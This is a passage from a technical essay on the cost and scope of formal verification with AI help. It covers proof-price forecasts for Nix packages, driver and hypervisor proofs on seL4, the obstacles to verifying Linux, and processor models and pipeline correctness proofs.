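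Companies that run many servers gain enough to pay for a proof like this on their own. AI companies gain from selling the tokens, and a new group of firms gains from selling the proofs. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* lists Harmonic, Theorem, Axiom Math and &Truth among these firms. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who runs &Truth with a co-founder, told Latent Space that people who test and scan software are never sure whether they have found all the problems. Someone who pays for bug-hunting therefore has no clear point at which to stop, whereas a proof of a given program can be completed.

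### Testing the two-month doubling

The Nix forecast is much more ambitious. Nix is a tool for installing software, and its public collection holds more than 100,000 packages, including the Linux kernel, web browsers and compilers. The forecast is for 14 months ahead, so it depends mostly on how fast the price falls.

Suppose that verifying one unit of code costs c₀ today and that this cost halves every d months. After t months it is:

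`c(t) = c₀ · 2^(−t/d)`

Someone who spends B dollars every month buys B/c(t) units in month t. Adding this up from now until month T gives the total work done:

`W = (B·d / (c₀·ln 2)) · (2^(T/d) − 1)`

Spending $134 million evenly over 14 months comes to about $9.6 million a month. The forecast may not have assumed even spending, but that matters little for testing how sensitive the forecast is. The table shows how many months the same work would take at today's price, so if the price never fell, the figure would be 14.

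| The price halves every | Work done in 14 months | Time to finish the same job at $9.6 million a month | Cost of finishing it in 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 366 | 14 months | $134 million |
| 3 months | 106 | 19 months | $465 million |
| 4 months | 60 | 24 months | $825 million |
| 6 months | 35 | 33 months | $1.4 billion |
| Never | 14 | 31 years | $3.5 billion |

If the price of a proof halves every six months, the same budget pays for only about a tenth of the work by the end of 2027. The funder can then multiply the budget by ten or wait until the middle of 2029. Waiting is far cheaper, at about $310 million in total. An error in the halving time therefore changes the completion date more than the total cost, as long as the price keeps falling.

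If the price halves every two months, half of the work happens in the project's last two months, when a dollar buys 64 to 128 times as much as it does today. The forecast therefore depends mostly on models that nobody has released yet. If the price followed the trend for six months and then stayed flat, the project would complete 23% of the planned work.

There are reasons to doubt the two-month halving time. It is based on only seven models, and a faster model doesn't necessarily make proofs cheaper, since a company can charge more for it. The token savings also look too small to explain it. Using 40% fewer tokens is about three-quarters of a halving, so savings alone would produce a two-month halving time only if a model that much better appeared every six weeks. Falling prices per token could explain part of the difference, and so could agents that need fewer attempts on large proofs than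 on small ones.

The other weakness is the 95% figure, which is a share of machine code by volume. The most useful targets for an attacker are a small part of that volume, so the remaining 5% could include the kernel and every browser.

### Whether the trend holds for harder proofs

All the figures so far are for proving that a fuzz test, which calls a library in one fixed way, never crashes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a library can pass such a proof and still be broken. Its example is a library that opens a file, reads pieces of it on request and closes it. Before each read, the code should limit the request to the number of bytes left, but it mistakenly uses the size of the whole file. The fuzz test opens the file, reads once and closes it. On a first read the two limits are the same, so the proof succeeds for every input. But a program that reads 40 bytes from a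 64-byte file and then asks for 40 more gets 16 bytes from beyond the end.

Lim and colleagues then found that the fuzz tests for 29 of the libraries in the Anthropic study mention 22.1% of a library's functions on average, and 6.5% for cJSON, a popular library for reading JSON data. They had agents write better test programs, which turn the input bytes into any sequence of calls that the library's documentation allows. These cover 89.3% of the functions on average. They can also be run as ordinary fuzz tests, which uncovered new bugs.

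The better test programs cover four times as many functions, but proving them will probably cost more than four times as much. A library with five functions allows almost ten million different sequences of ten calls, so a prover cannot check each one. It has to find an invariant that every function preserves in every state a legal program can reach. For the file library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the file. Invariants were also the expensive part of the seL4 proof. Lim and colleagues have released their test programs as a challenge, so someone may soon find out what proving them costs.

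Anthropic and Theorem have released a proof for OpenSSL, but Lim and colleagues left the library out. They judged that nobody could properly review a test program covering all of its more than 2,000 functions. Someone could therefore spend the $220,000 and get a proof, even though nobody could say confidently what a proof about OpenSSL as a whole should state.

The one good data point for kernels comes from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), which describes using Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel from MIT for teaching operating systems. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, runs on several cores, and was not designed with proof in mind. The work took 102 days, which for two people is at most seven person-months. The seL4 team estimated that verifying another kernel like its own would take six person-years, so AI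 appears to have cut the human effort about tenfold, even though xv6's concurrency makes proofs harder.

The comparison makes AI look slightly better than it should. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had worked on verified systems for a decade, and their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as their paper because they designed the abstractions and intermediate specifications themselves. Their theorem also doesn't cover confidentiality. Zeldovich co-wrote the Anthropic study too, so the two results are not fully independent.

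The xv6 proof has 1.6 million lines for 8,725 machine instructions, or about 183 lines per instruction, while the typical no-crash proof has 33. Part of the difference comes from the framework, which a second kernel could reuse, and part from the proofs about xv6's shell and other small programs. If token use rises in proportion to proof length, verifying an instruction in a kernel costs up to five or six times as much as verifying one in a fuzz test. If prices halve every two months, the kernel price would fall to today's fuzz-test price in about five months. The larger worry is that the cost per instruction may grow with the size of the kernel. xv6 is smaller than seL4, and these results don't show what would happen in a kernel a thousand times as long.

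Functional correctness is cheapest to prove where somebody has already written the specification, as in cryptography. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, is written entirely by language models in assembly, with Lean proofs that each algorithm matches its specification and takes the same time whatever the secret data. It covers every algorithm that a leading Python cryptography package uses, on six types of processor. Verified Garbage also suggests that having a model write new code along with its proof could avoid the cost of verifying old code, though somebody would then have to persuade the maintainers of 15,700 packages to switch.

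The price also depends on the processor. Most people who install Nix packages have x86 or Arm machines, and Leip notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V. Until someone builds the reusable part of the proofs for their processor, a price measured on RISC-V is a lower bound for them.

### Costs that tokens leave out

People still have to read the theorem. The proof that Signal's code keeps messages secret depends on 26,000 lines of specifications and instruction descriptions. If an expert reads 50 lines an hour and charges $200 an hour, the review takes 520 hours and costs $104,000, about half the reported price of verifying OpenSSL. A better prover does not shorten this review.

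If the token cost of a proof keeps falling and the cost of review doesn't, review soon makes up most of the price. If a proof needs $200,000 of tokens and $100,000 of review, and the token cost halves every two months, then after 14 months the tokens cost about $1,600, a 128th of the original amount. The review still costs $100,000, so the total has fallen only by a factor of three. Models can help with the review by explaining definitions or looking for cases where a specification gives a strange answer, but people who accept the results without checking them are back to trusting the model.

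El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the same imbalance in mathematics. In August, OpenAI published ten results with proofs that Lean had checked. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements that people have to read take up 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements contain 218 definitions written for these results, which readers can't trust as they would definitions from a standard library. Four weeks later, experts were still arguing about whether one of the ten formal statements meant what OpenAI said it did. Software specifications are harder to check in one way, because there is often no agreed informal statement to compare them with.

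Checking proofs is cheap but can be slow. An hour on one processor core costs a few cents, so rechecking all 239 proofs would cost little even if each took all day. But a maintainer who has just learned of a security hole wants to release the fix that afternoon. If writing and checking the new proof takes three days, the maintainer will release the fix without it, and people will install an unproved version during those three days. Slow checking also delays the agents, which wait for the checker after each attempt.

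After the first proof, every new release must be proved again, and so must every rebuild with a new compiler. Such rebuilds are routine on Nix, where an update to a basic component such as the compiler rebuilds nearly the whole package collection. If re-proving a release costs a tenth of the original proof and OpenSSL has six releases a year, the upkeep is $132,000 a year on top of the first $220,000. The actual fraction depends on how much of the old proof can be reused. Adding reply capabilities, a small change to seL4, cost more than a tenth of the original proof.

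AI may help most with repairing broken proofs, because the work is tedious. The Anthropic study already relied on AI for this. Whenever Claude found a real bug, it patched the library, a tool regenerated the theorem for the new file, and Claude proved the new theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their whole 1.6-million-line proof from Rocq to Lean, which few teams would have attempted by hand.

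### Forecasts and doubts

Kleppmann argued a year ago that demand for proofs would grow as they became cheaper, because people need some way to trust AI-written code and reading it all is slow. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further. In it, a formal-methods specialist who built software with a fleet of AI agents reports that checking everything made the work faster overall, because nobody could have used code produced that quickly without checking it. This is one expert's experience, and the paper does not claim that others would get the same result.

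The largest fall is in mathematics. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper in which OpenAI settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI took 17 hours. Cook calls this a fall of four orders of magnitude, but the estimate assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long as a page of an undergraduate textbook. The 17 hours are also elapsed time on a very large number of machines, so the cost must have fallen much less than the time. A research paper is also easier to formalise than a kernel is to verify, because its author has already given the argument.

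The more cautious forecasts depend on program size. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* rates verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk but still demanding investment, and verifying programs of more than a million lines as high-risk. It recommends making a concrete plan, before work starts, for getting people to adopt the verified code. For organisations that need results sooner, it recommends using other defences as well. Most of the libraries in the Anthropic study have fewer than 200,000 lines. OpenSSL is between the two limits, and Linux, at about 40 million lines, is far above the second.

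Some people who know both methods well are not yet convinced. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) is by a researcher who left formal methods for fuzzing because formal methods did not scale, and who now asks whether generative AI changes that. Nethermind sells proofs, mainly for cryptocurrency systems, and so has reason to be optimistic. Yet its *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* concludes that for most software, a proof never costs less than carrying the risk of going without one.

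This is right for a program whose failure does little harm, such as a game or an internal report. It is less clearly right for shared components. A company deciding whether to verify its own copy of OpenSSL will compare $220,000 with its own risk and decide against it. The combined risk across the 15,700 packages is much larger, but no one is comparing that total with the price.

### Proofs against losses

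These sums are small compared with worldwide spending on information security, which the research firm Gartner put at $213 billion in 2025. The Nix forecast is 0.06% of that. If the price halves only every six months, finishing on time would cost $1.4 billion, or 0.7%. Governments could pay either without much difficulty.

The losses this spending would prevent are harder to estimate. People reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, but more than four-fifths of that was fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money and the victims' software may have worked perfectly. Memory errors matter far more in attacks on the software itself. Microsoft has said they account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixes each year, and the no-crash proofs rule out most such errors in the code they cover.

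Preventing other losses requires proving a stronger theorem. Nethermind cites Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange from which attackers took roughly $128 million, almost as much as the whole Nix forecast. The attackers exploited the way the exchange rounded numbers in its trade calculations. Nothing crashed and no memory was corrupted, so a proof that the code never crashes would still have succeeded. An attempt to prove that no sequence of trades can take out more than it puts in would have failed at the rounding step, but someone would have had to think of proving that property.

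## Proofs for drivers, hypervisors and general-purpose kernels

On a machine running seL4, the next code to verify is the drivers and services just above the kernel. Most are a few hundred lines long, so the proofs should be manageable, but they face a problem that seL4's proof does not solve.

### From a proved kernel to a proved system

The gateway between two guests and the network sleeps until a driver signals that it has put an arriving packet in shared memory. seL4's theorems guarantee that neither program can reach memory it has not been given, but not that the gateway ever wakes up or then looks at the right packet. That depends on the code of both programs and on how the kernel's system calls behave from a program's point of view.

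LionsOS builds its components with Microkit, a small framework for seL4. Microkit's library runs a loop that makes the system call `seL4_Recv`, sleeps until a signal arrives, and then calls the function the programmer wrote for that signal. To prove anything about the gateway, a verifier needs a Hoare triple for the sleeping call, roughly:

```
{ the gateway may receive signals from the driver }
  seL4_Recv
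{ a signal has arrived, and the gateway's private memory is unchanged }
```

Trustworthy Systems' *Closing the Kernel-Userland Gap* explains that the group's proofs about Microkit, its driver framework and LionsOS all assume statements of this kind. The group is still proving that seL4 satisfies them.

This is hard because the abstract specification describes the kernel from the inside. One step begins when some program enters the kernel and ends when the kernel returns to some program, possibly a different one. The gateway's single call spreads over many such steps:

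1. The gateway calls `seL4_Recv`. No signal is waiting, so the kernel marks the gateway as blocked and runs another program.
2. Other programs make system calls and timer interrupts arrive. None of this concerns the gateway.
3. The driver calls `seL4_Signal`. The kernel marks the gateway as ready but may go on running the driver.
4. Some later step picks the gateway to run, and only then does its call return.

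The refinement proof covers each step individually, but the triple describes all of them together, with any number of irrelevant steps in between. Sison says that, as far as he knows, verifying such calls is an unsolved problem when a program waits for another program and not just for a device.

For each program, he defines the part of the kernel's state that matters to it: its capabilities, the memory only it can write to, and its waiting signals. In a Microkit system, no other program holds capabilities to change most of this state, so steps irrelevant to the program should not change it. By July he had proved that the receive operation itself leaves most of this state unchanged, returns the right signal if one is already waiting, and otherwise correctly records that the program is blocked. He still had to join the steps into one call. In *Dividing Big-Step*, Sewell describes splitting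 the specification's large steps into smaller ones for the same purpose. In his slides, he says he doesn't know when the work will be finished.

### What a driver proof has to show

A network card and its driver share a ring of N slots in memory. Each slot holds the address of an empty buffer. When a packet arrives, the card writes it into the buffer by DMA, stores its length and sets a flag called `done`. The core of a simplified driver looks like this:

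```
while (ring[i].done) {
    give_to_gateway(ring[i].addr, ring[i].len);
    ring[i].addr = take_free_buffer();
    ring[i].done = 0;          // the card may use this slot again
    i = (i + 1) % N;
}
sleep_until_interrupt();
```

A proof that this driver works has five parts.

1. The verifier writes a model of the card. It might state that the card writes only to buffers in slots where `done` is 0, sets `done` only after it has finished writing, and never reports a length greater than the buffer's.
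2. Every address the driver gives the card must lie in the memory set aside for packets. This fails if `take_free_buffer` returns zero when no buffers are left, because the card would then write the next packet to address zero. On a machine without an IOMMU, this part also justifies seL4's assumption about DMA.
3. The card, the driver and the gateway must never use the same buffer at once. Suppose a programmer sets `done` to 0 before replacing the address. The card can then write a new packet into a buffer that the gateway already has, so the gateway may approve a harmless packet and forward the one that replaced it. Testers will rarely see this, because the packet has to arrive between two instructions. On Arm, the card may see the two writes in the wrong order even if the programmer got them right, so the driver also needs an instruction that enforces the order.
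4. The gateway must receive each packet once, unchanged and in order.
5. A packet that arrives after the last test of `done` but before the driver falls asleep must still wake it. This depends on the kernel remembering the signal, so the proof needs the missing triples for system calls.

Galois verified an Ethernet driver for a deployed system. Michal Podhradsky told the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit that his team chose to verify an existing C driver because the schedule and budget were tight. They used CN, a tool from Cambridge that lets programmers attach specifications to C functions. They had to replace the seL4 system calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications, so they assumed most of what the fifth part needs.

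The first part is also weak if the model comes from a datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW is instead extracting device models from Verilog, the code that defines a chip's circuits, and proving that the models match the Verilog. This work can also show that the device itself has no faults. He can do this because his group designed the chip, an open-source RISC-V system called Serengeti. Makers of commercial network cards rarely publish their Verilog.

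UNSW also has a language for writing such drivers, called Pancake. It is about as low-level as C but has much simpler formal semantics, and its compiler has been proved correct. Verifiers can translate a Pancake program into a form that an SMT solver checks, or prove harder properties by hand in a proof assistant. Miki Tanaka reported at the summit that the language is now mature enough for the group's systems engineers to port C components to it.

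At the next layer up, network protocols, Alain Kägi of Lewis & Clark College verified a C implementation of UDP, a simple protocol for sending packets. Fast network code treats the same bytes as several types of data at once, for example as a header and as numbers to add up for a checksum. Verifiers usually save work by showing once that pointers to different types never overlap, but that shortcut fails here, so Kägi had to analyse the overlaps by hand. He also rewrote some of the code to make the proof easier, without making the code slower.

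DARPA's PROVERS programme aims to make these methods usable by ordinary engineers. It funds Proofcraft's work on the time-budget version of seL4 for Arm and also funds INSPECTA, a project led by Collins Aerospace. INSPECTA's engineers write a contract for each component in a design model, and a tool called HAMR generates Rust or C code for seL4 with the contract attached. Engineers can use the contract for proofs, tests, and a monitor that checks it while the system runs. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University, who leads HAMR, reported that AI agents now write models, contracts, code and proofs in a set sequence, and people review the results at fixed points.

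Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes a more modest use of AI. A language model writes CN specifications for existing C functions, and CN tests each one by building memory that fits the precondition and running the function. The model could not write CN without a tutorial. This approach saves people much of the tedious writing, but the resulting specifications have only passed tests.

Even proofs of every component may not be enough to show that the whole system works. If the driver waits for the gateway to return a buffer while the gateway waits for the driver to deliver a packet, both may satisfy their contracts even though no packets get through. Someone also has to state and prove that the whole system makes progress.

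### Hypervisors

A hypervisor can be easier to verify than a kernel, because the isolation of its guests depends mostly on one mechanism. A guest's own page tables translate a program's addresses into what the guest treats as physical memory. The processor then translates those into real physical addresses using a second set of tables, which the guest cannot see. Guests cannot read each other's memory through the processor if no page appears in two guests' second tables without permission and every page is cleared before it passes from one guest to another.

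Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has built this into a product. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small Rust program that controls the second tables on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processors. The rest of the hypervisor still creates and schedules guests, but it has less privilege and must send the engine a request, called a hypercall, for every change to a guest's memory. Even if an attacker takes over the larger hypervisor, the engine will not map one customer's memory into another customer's machine. According to InfoQ (2026), Graviton5 machines are the first in a major public cloud with a formally verified isolation boundary in production.

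AWS proved that the hypercalls follow their specification, always finish, and never cause a memory error or a runtime error. Rust code stops at once if it tries to use a missing value, for example, and if the engine stopped this way, it could crash every customer's workload on the machine.

The security theorems resemble seL4's. The integrity theorem requires that operations on other guests leave a guest's private state unchanged. *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (PLDI 2026) describes a confidentiality theorem that compares two runs, as seL4's does, but permits a list of leaks. What the theorem protects therefore depends on the list, which is needed because a hypervisor must learn some information about a guest to serve it. For example, if a guest touches an address with no memory behind it, the hypervisor has to learn the address before it can supply a page.

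AWS wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, as the seL4 team did. The announcement *Nitro Isolation Engine* gave its size as about 260,000 lines in 2025, and AWS (2026) now gives 330,000. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, an article about the proof assistant, much of this consists of specifications, which describe the Graviton5 processor, the Rust code of the hypercalls, what each hypercall should do, and what security means. If the description of the processor is wrong, the theorems may not hold on the real chip. None of the properties AWS lists guarantees a customer a fair share of processor time.

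Google's pKVM does a similar job on Android phones. It runs the part of KVM that controls guests' memory with more privilege than the rest of the Linux kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel still cannot read a protected guest's memory. Cambridge researchers used CN to verify one substantial component, the memory allocator. For the whole hypervisor, they wrote an executable specification and compared pKVM's behaviour with it on each call during tests. They found several critical bugs this way, but testing cannot show that none remain.

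Arm has moved part of the job into hardware. Its newer designs support guests called realms, whose memory the ordinary hypervisor cannot read. A small program called the Realm Management Monitor manages the realms. In 2022, researchers from Columbia University and Arm proved an early version correct and secure, including its behaviour when several cores call it at once. Engineers at Arm later proved security properties of the written specification. They also compared a prototype with the specification, using an automatic tool that examines executions only up to a fixed length. The code has changed since then.

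| Software | Size | What people proved | Tool | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro Isolation Engine | 330,000 lines of models and proofs | Functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality | Isabelle/HOL | The processor model, the rest of the hypervisor, and fair shares of time |
| pKVM | Roughly 10,000 lines of C | One component, with tests against a full specification for the rest | CN, run-time comparison | Most of the code |
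| Realm Management Monitor | A few thousand lines | Correctness and security of an early version | Rocq, HOL4 and a bounded checker | Later versions and the hardware beneath |

Much of the difference between these rows comes from when verification began. AWS designed its engine to be verified from the start. Google's engineers wrote pKVM in ordinary C with locks for several cores, and people who later wanted to specify it had to work out what it was supposed to do.

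### What Linux has that seL4 avoided

The Linux kernel has the same problem a few thousand times over. The most obvious obstacle is its size, 40 million lines, but that alone might be manageable if proofs took little work. Three other features are harder to deal with.

Linux runs many system calls at once on many cores, often without locks. One core may remove an entry from a list while another is reading it. The first core must then wait until no other core might still be reading the entry before its memory can be reused. Otherwise, a reader would follow a pointer to unrelated data. A verifier has to show that no reader keeps such a pointer too long, everywhere this technique is used. seL4's designers avoided this problem by letting only one system call run at a time.

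Linux also has no counterpart to seL4's abstract specification. Manual pages describe its system calls, but the developers' rule against breaking working programs can oblige them to preserve undocumented behaviour too. Inside the kernel, the rule for which lock a driver must hold before calling a function may exist only in a comment or in the author's memory. Anyone verifying Linux would therefore have to derive the specification from the code, and could easily write the code's bugs into it.

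Linux developers merge well over 10,000 changes into each release, and a release comes out every nine or ten weeks. If one change in a hundred broke an important invariant and each proof repair took a person-month, far less than the repair for reply capabilities took on seL4, each release would need about 100 person-months of proof repair, or some 45 people working full time. Linux also has more than 10,000 build options, and a proof about one configuration does not cover another.

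The cost of verifying Linux depends more on whether it splits into independent modules than on its total size. In a reader comment on the Linux news site LWN, DemiMarie (2025, *Formal verification techniques*) guessed that proving Linux would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, if not trillions, because the effort grows with the square of a module's size. This guess can be roughly checked against seL4's records. At $127 per line, a module of seL4's size costs about $1.1 million, and 40 million lines divided into such modules would cost about $5 billion. If cost grows with the square of module size, the total would be about $58 billion with modules of 100,000 lines and about $580 billion with modules of a million lines. These figures are for human labour, and AI has since reduced the cost. Reaching the low figure, though, would require someone to write down exactly what each module may assume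 about the others, and Linux lacks this information.

This gap also affects proofs about programs that run on Linux. Anthropic's theorems and Leip's each rely on a model of how Linux handles system calls, and nobody has proved that Linux behaves like either model.

### What people have proved about Linux

The existing proofs cover small pieces. Researchers have verified individual functions of the scheduler, such as the one that decides whether a core should redistribute threads among its neighbours. A group at the University of Washington verified compilers inside Linux that turn small user-supplied programs into machine code, and found 16 new bugs in the process. Linux also contains verified routines for the encryption method Curve25519.

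The newest addition is Claude's proof about the kernel's zlib code. The standard that the code follows is RFC 1950, as OpenNET reports. A stream in this format is a short header, the compressed data and a four-byte checksum called Adler-32. The checksum illustrates why this is a stronger result than a no-crash proof. For data bytes d₁ to dₙ, the standard defines two sums:

```
A = 1 + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ                 (mod 65521)
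B = the sum of all the running values of A (mod 65521)
checksum = 65536 · B + A
```

For "abc", whose character codes are 97, 98 and 99, the running values of A are 98, 196 and 295. B is their sum, 589, and the checksum is 38,600,999. Taking the remainder after every byte would be slow, so the code adds up 5,552 bytes at a time before taking the remainder on division by 65,521. A block of 5,552 bytes is the largest for which B always fits in 32 bits. With 5,553, a long run of bytes with the value 255 could make the sum wrap around. The program would still run and pass nearly every test, but it would occasionally reject a good file or compute a checksum that other software rejects. Anyone proving conformity therefore has to show that 5,552 is safe.

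zlib suits this treatment unusually well. It has a written standard, it turns one block of bytes into another, and it doesn't operate hardware or share data with other cores. It also hardly ever changes. It amounts to perhaps one line in ten thousand of the kernel, and few of the other lines have all these advantages.

### Which approach suits which machine

Someone who wants more assurance than Linux offers can verify parts of it, replace it with a small verified kernel, or run it on top of a small verified program.

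Proving parts of Linux makes sense for code that reads untrusted data and has a written standard, such as decompression and cryptography. Billions of devices run this code, so one proof benefits them all. Such proofs do little for isolation, because Linux does not isolate the parts of its kernel from one another. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic found a buffer overflow in Linux's network file system code that had been there since 2003. A proof of the kernel's zlib decompression code would not have stopped an attacker from exploiting that bug.

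Replacement works best for devices with a fixed job. QNX, an unverified commercial microkernel, runs in over 275 million cars, according to one of the summit's speakers, so manufacturers will evidently use a smaller kernel instead of Linux when they write most of the software anyway. European law may soon give them a reason to choose a verified one. June Andronick persuaded the drafters of the EU's security standard for operating systems, which is not yet final, to accept proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as ways of meeting its requirements. Under the earlier draft, the maker of a proved kernel would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors.

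On a server or a developer's machine, replacement fails because there aren't enough drivers and programs. LionsOS can now start Windows on an x86 version of seL4, but it runs Windows as a guest, which is the third approach.

For machines that run other people's code, the evidence favours that third approach. AWS sells it, and Android phones use a partly verified form of it. A Columbia group applied it to existing software by moving the code in KVM that protects guests into a core of about 3,800 lines. They proved in Rocq that the core keeps guests' data confidential and intact on multiprocessor machines, and left the rest of Linux unproved. The proof has to be kept up to date with changes to the core, but the rest of Linux can keep changing every day.

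The arrangement protects guests from each other and from the host, but data a guest sends to a disk or network still passes through unproved code, so the guest has to encrypt it. The host can also stop running a guest.

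## Proofs for processors, accelerators and firmware

The proofs of seL4 and of AWS's isolation engine both start from a description of the processor. They stop applying if the chip behaves differently, or if other code on the machine can change the kernel's memory. A server has plenty of such code. Its management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that usually runs its own copy of Linux, starts as soon as the server is plugged in and lets administrators restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. When the server is switched on, the main processor runs a little code stored permanently in the chip, then the boot firmware, which sets up the memory and devices and loads the kernel. On x86 machines, part of the firmware stays in memory, runs with more privilege than the kernel, and can interrupt it at any moment. The disk, the network card and the graphics processor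 each run their own firmware.

### A forged patch for the processor

Even the processor runs software, short internal programs called microcode that carry out complicated instructions. Manufacturers repair faulty chips by issuing microcode patches, which the firmware or the kernel loads each time the machine starts. The chip accepts only patches signed by the manufacturer.

In early 2025, security researchers at Google disclosed that they could forge patches for several generations of AMD processors. To check a signature, a chip first condenses the signed data into a short value. AMD used a function for this that is safe only if its key stays secret. But every chip contained the key, which was an example published in a US standard. Anyone who knows the key can construct different data with the same short value, so the chip accepts a forged patch as AMD's own.

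The researchers demonstrated the flaw with a patch that made the random-number instruction always return 4. If someone loaded that patch on a machine running seL4, every system call would still follow the specification, but an attacker could guess any encryption key that a program generated using only that instruction.

Loading a patch requires kernel privilege, so a program running on seL4 could not do it. An attacker would have to get in earlier, for instance through the boot firmware. A proof that AMD's circuits implement AMD's design would not have exposed the flaw, because the weak function was part of the design. Exposing it would have required trying to prove that nobody without AMD's private key can get a patch accepted.

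### Writing down what a processor does

Intel's manual for its processors has 5,252 pages and Arm's has 11,952, mostly English text with some pseudocode. Proofs about compiled code need an instruction-set model instead. Many recent models use Sail, a language designed for the purpose. Simplified, the RISC-V instruction that adds two registers looks like this in Sail:

```
function execute(ADD(rd, rs1, rs2)) = {
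  X(rd)  = X(rs1) + X(rs2);
  nextPC = PC + 4
}
```

The definition of an instruction that reads memory is much longer, because it must specify how to look up the address in the page tables, how to check the permissions, and what happens if the check fails. Sail's tools can turn the same text into an emulator and into definitions for a proof assistant, so people can test the same model their proofs use.

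Developers can test a processor model by running an instruction with the same starting values on the model and on a real chip, then comparing every register. They can also start an operating system on the model, which executes billions of instructions in combinations that testers are unlikely to think of. The Arm model comes from Arm's own machine-readable specification, and its developers checked it with Arm's test suite. The RISC-V model is the official reference, and a task group maintains it.

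Several kinds of proof rely on the RISC-V model. According to the Ethereum Foundation, a proof about SP1, a virtual processor whose results come with a cryptographic proof, treats the model as the "ultimate source of truth". The xv6 proof also builds on it. A mistake in the model would therefore affect many theorems, but the model's many users also make it more likely that someone would notice it.

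x86 lagged behind. Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) wrote a model that people could run and test, but it covered only the instructions available to ordinary programs. It had no page tables or interrupts, so nobody could use it to verify a kernel. Zellic's Lean model has the same limit.

*sail-x86* (2026) describes a much broader model, which researchers built in Sail with substantial help from language models. It includes the main mechanisms kernels rely on. Unmodified versions of Linux, FreeBSD and Windows 95 boot on it, and a Linux system running on the model can run a virtual machine using KVM. Old systems are a useful test because they use parts of x86 that modern software hardly touches. The work also exposed an error in the pseudocode of Intel's manual and a place where Linux relies on behaviour the manual leaves undefined.

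Researchers can also use the model to check whether two pieces of machine code do the same thing. For example, `mov eax, 0` and the shorter `xor eax, eax` both put zero in a register, but the second also changes the processor's flags, so replacing the first with the second is wrong if a later instruction reads those flags. The researchers asked a language model to shorten 5,446 blocks of handwritten assembly from seven programs. They proved 714 of its rewrites correct and found counterexamples to another 41, so about one in 18 of the rewrites they proved or disproved would have changed what the code does.

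A model like this removes one obstacle to checking seL4's binary on x86, where the isolation theorems are also still missing.

An instruction-set model usually covers only the processor core. Separate manuals describe the rest of the chip, including memory controllers, device buses and the units that control which component may access which addresses. *Sockeye* (2025) presents a language for transcribing those manuals into a form that a solver can check. Its developers applied it to eight real platforms and found two critical errors in the documentation and a previously unknown critical vulnerability in hardware already on sale, which the manufacturer has since fixed. They also proved a total of four security properties across three of the platforms.

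Even a perfect transcription describes the processor its makers intended, which may differ from the one they built. OSDev Wiki's *CPU Bugs* records that Matt Dillon, the lead developer of the operating system DragonFly BSD, traced crashes under heavy load to a fault in some AMD chips. Certain sequences of instructions that remove values from the stack could leave the stack pointer wrong, and correcting the kernel's logic could not have fixed the chip. Manufacturers publish lists of known faults, but Luu complains in *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015* that many entries mention only "unpredictable system behavior". Someone writing a proof cannot tell from such an entry which theorem the fault breaks.

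### Proving that a pipeline is correct

Engineers describe a circuit in a language such as SystemVerilog, listing its registers and how to compute their next values at every clock tick. A program translates this description into gates and wires. Proofs about processors usually concern the description.

The main difficulty is that a processor works on several instructions at once. Take a processor with two stages. The first fetches an instruction and reads the registers it names, and the second does the addition and stores the result. While one instruction is in the second stage, the next is already in the first:

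```
add x1, x2, x3     // x1 = x2 + x3
add x4, x1, x1     // x4 = x1 + x1
```

Suppose x1 holds 0, x2 holds 5 and x3 holds 7. The second instruction reads x1 while the first instruction is still computing x1's new value, so it gets 0 instead of 12. Designers solve this with forwarding, in which the circuit passes the new value straight to the first stage if that stage needs a register the second stage is about to write.

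Forwarding is easy to get slightly wrong. On RISC-V, register x0 always holds zero, and the processor discards anything a program writes to it. If the first instruction had written to x0 and the second had read from it, a circuit that didn't treat x0 as a special case would forward 12, and the second instruction would compute 24 instead of 0. Programs rarely write to x0 and then read it, so ordinary software might run for months without triggering the fault.

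Bounded model checking uses a solver to look for such faults. Starting from the circuit's reset state, the solver searches for any sequence of instructions that leads to a wrong result within, say, 20 ticks. It considers every sequence at once and would find the x0 fault quickly. But each extra tick adds another copy of the circuit to the formula, and the result doesn't cover anything after tick 20, so the check would miss a fault that appears only after an internal counter reaches 1,000.

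A full proof uses the same idea as seL4's refinement proofs. For any state s of the circuit, let abs(s) be the registers as they will look once the instruction waiting in the second stage has finished. If i is the instruction the circuit fetches next, and s′ is the state one tick later, the condition to prove is:

`Spec(abs(s), i) = abs(s′)`

`Spec` is the instruction-set model. After the first tick in the example, x1 still contains 0 and the addition 5 + 7 is waiting in the second stage, so abs(s) has x1 = 12. According to the model, the next instruction sets x4 to 24. With forwarding, the second stage now holds 12 + 12, so abs(s′) has x4 = 24 too. Without forwarding, it holds 0 + 0, so abs(s′) has x4 = 0 and the two sides differ.

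The solver has to check only one tick, starting from an arbitrary state, because a condition that holds for that tick holds for every tick by induction. *Design and Large Scale Formal Verification of Modern Embedded Microprocessors* uses this argument and also requires the circuit to send the same reads and writes to memory as the model does. A separate proof must show that every instruction finishes, as it must for seL4's system calls.

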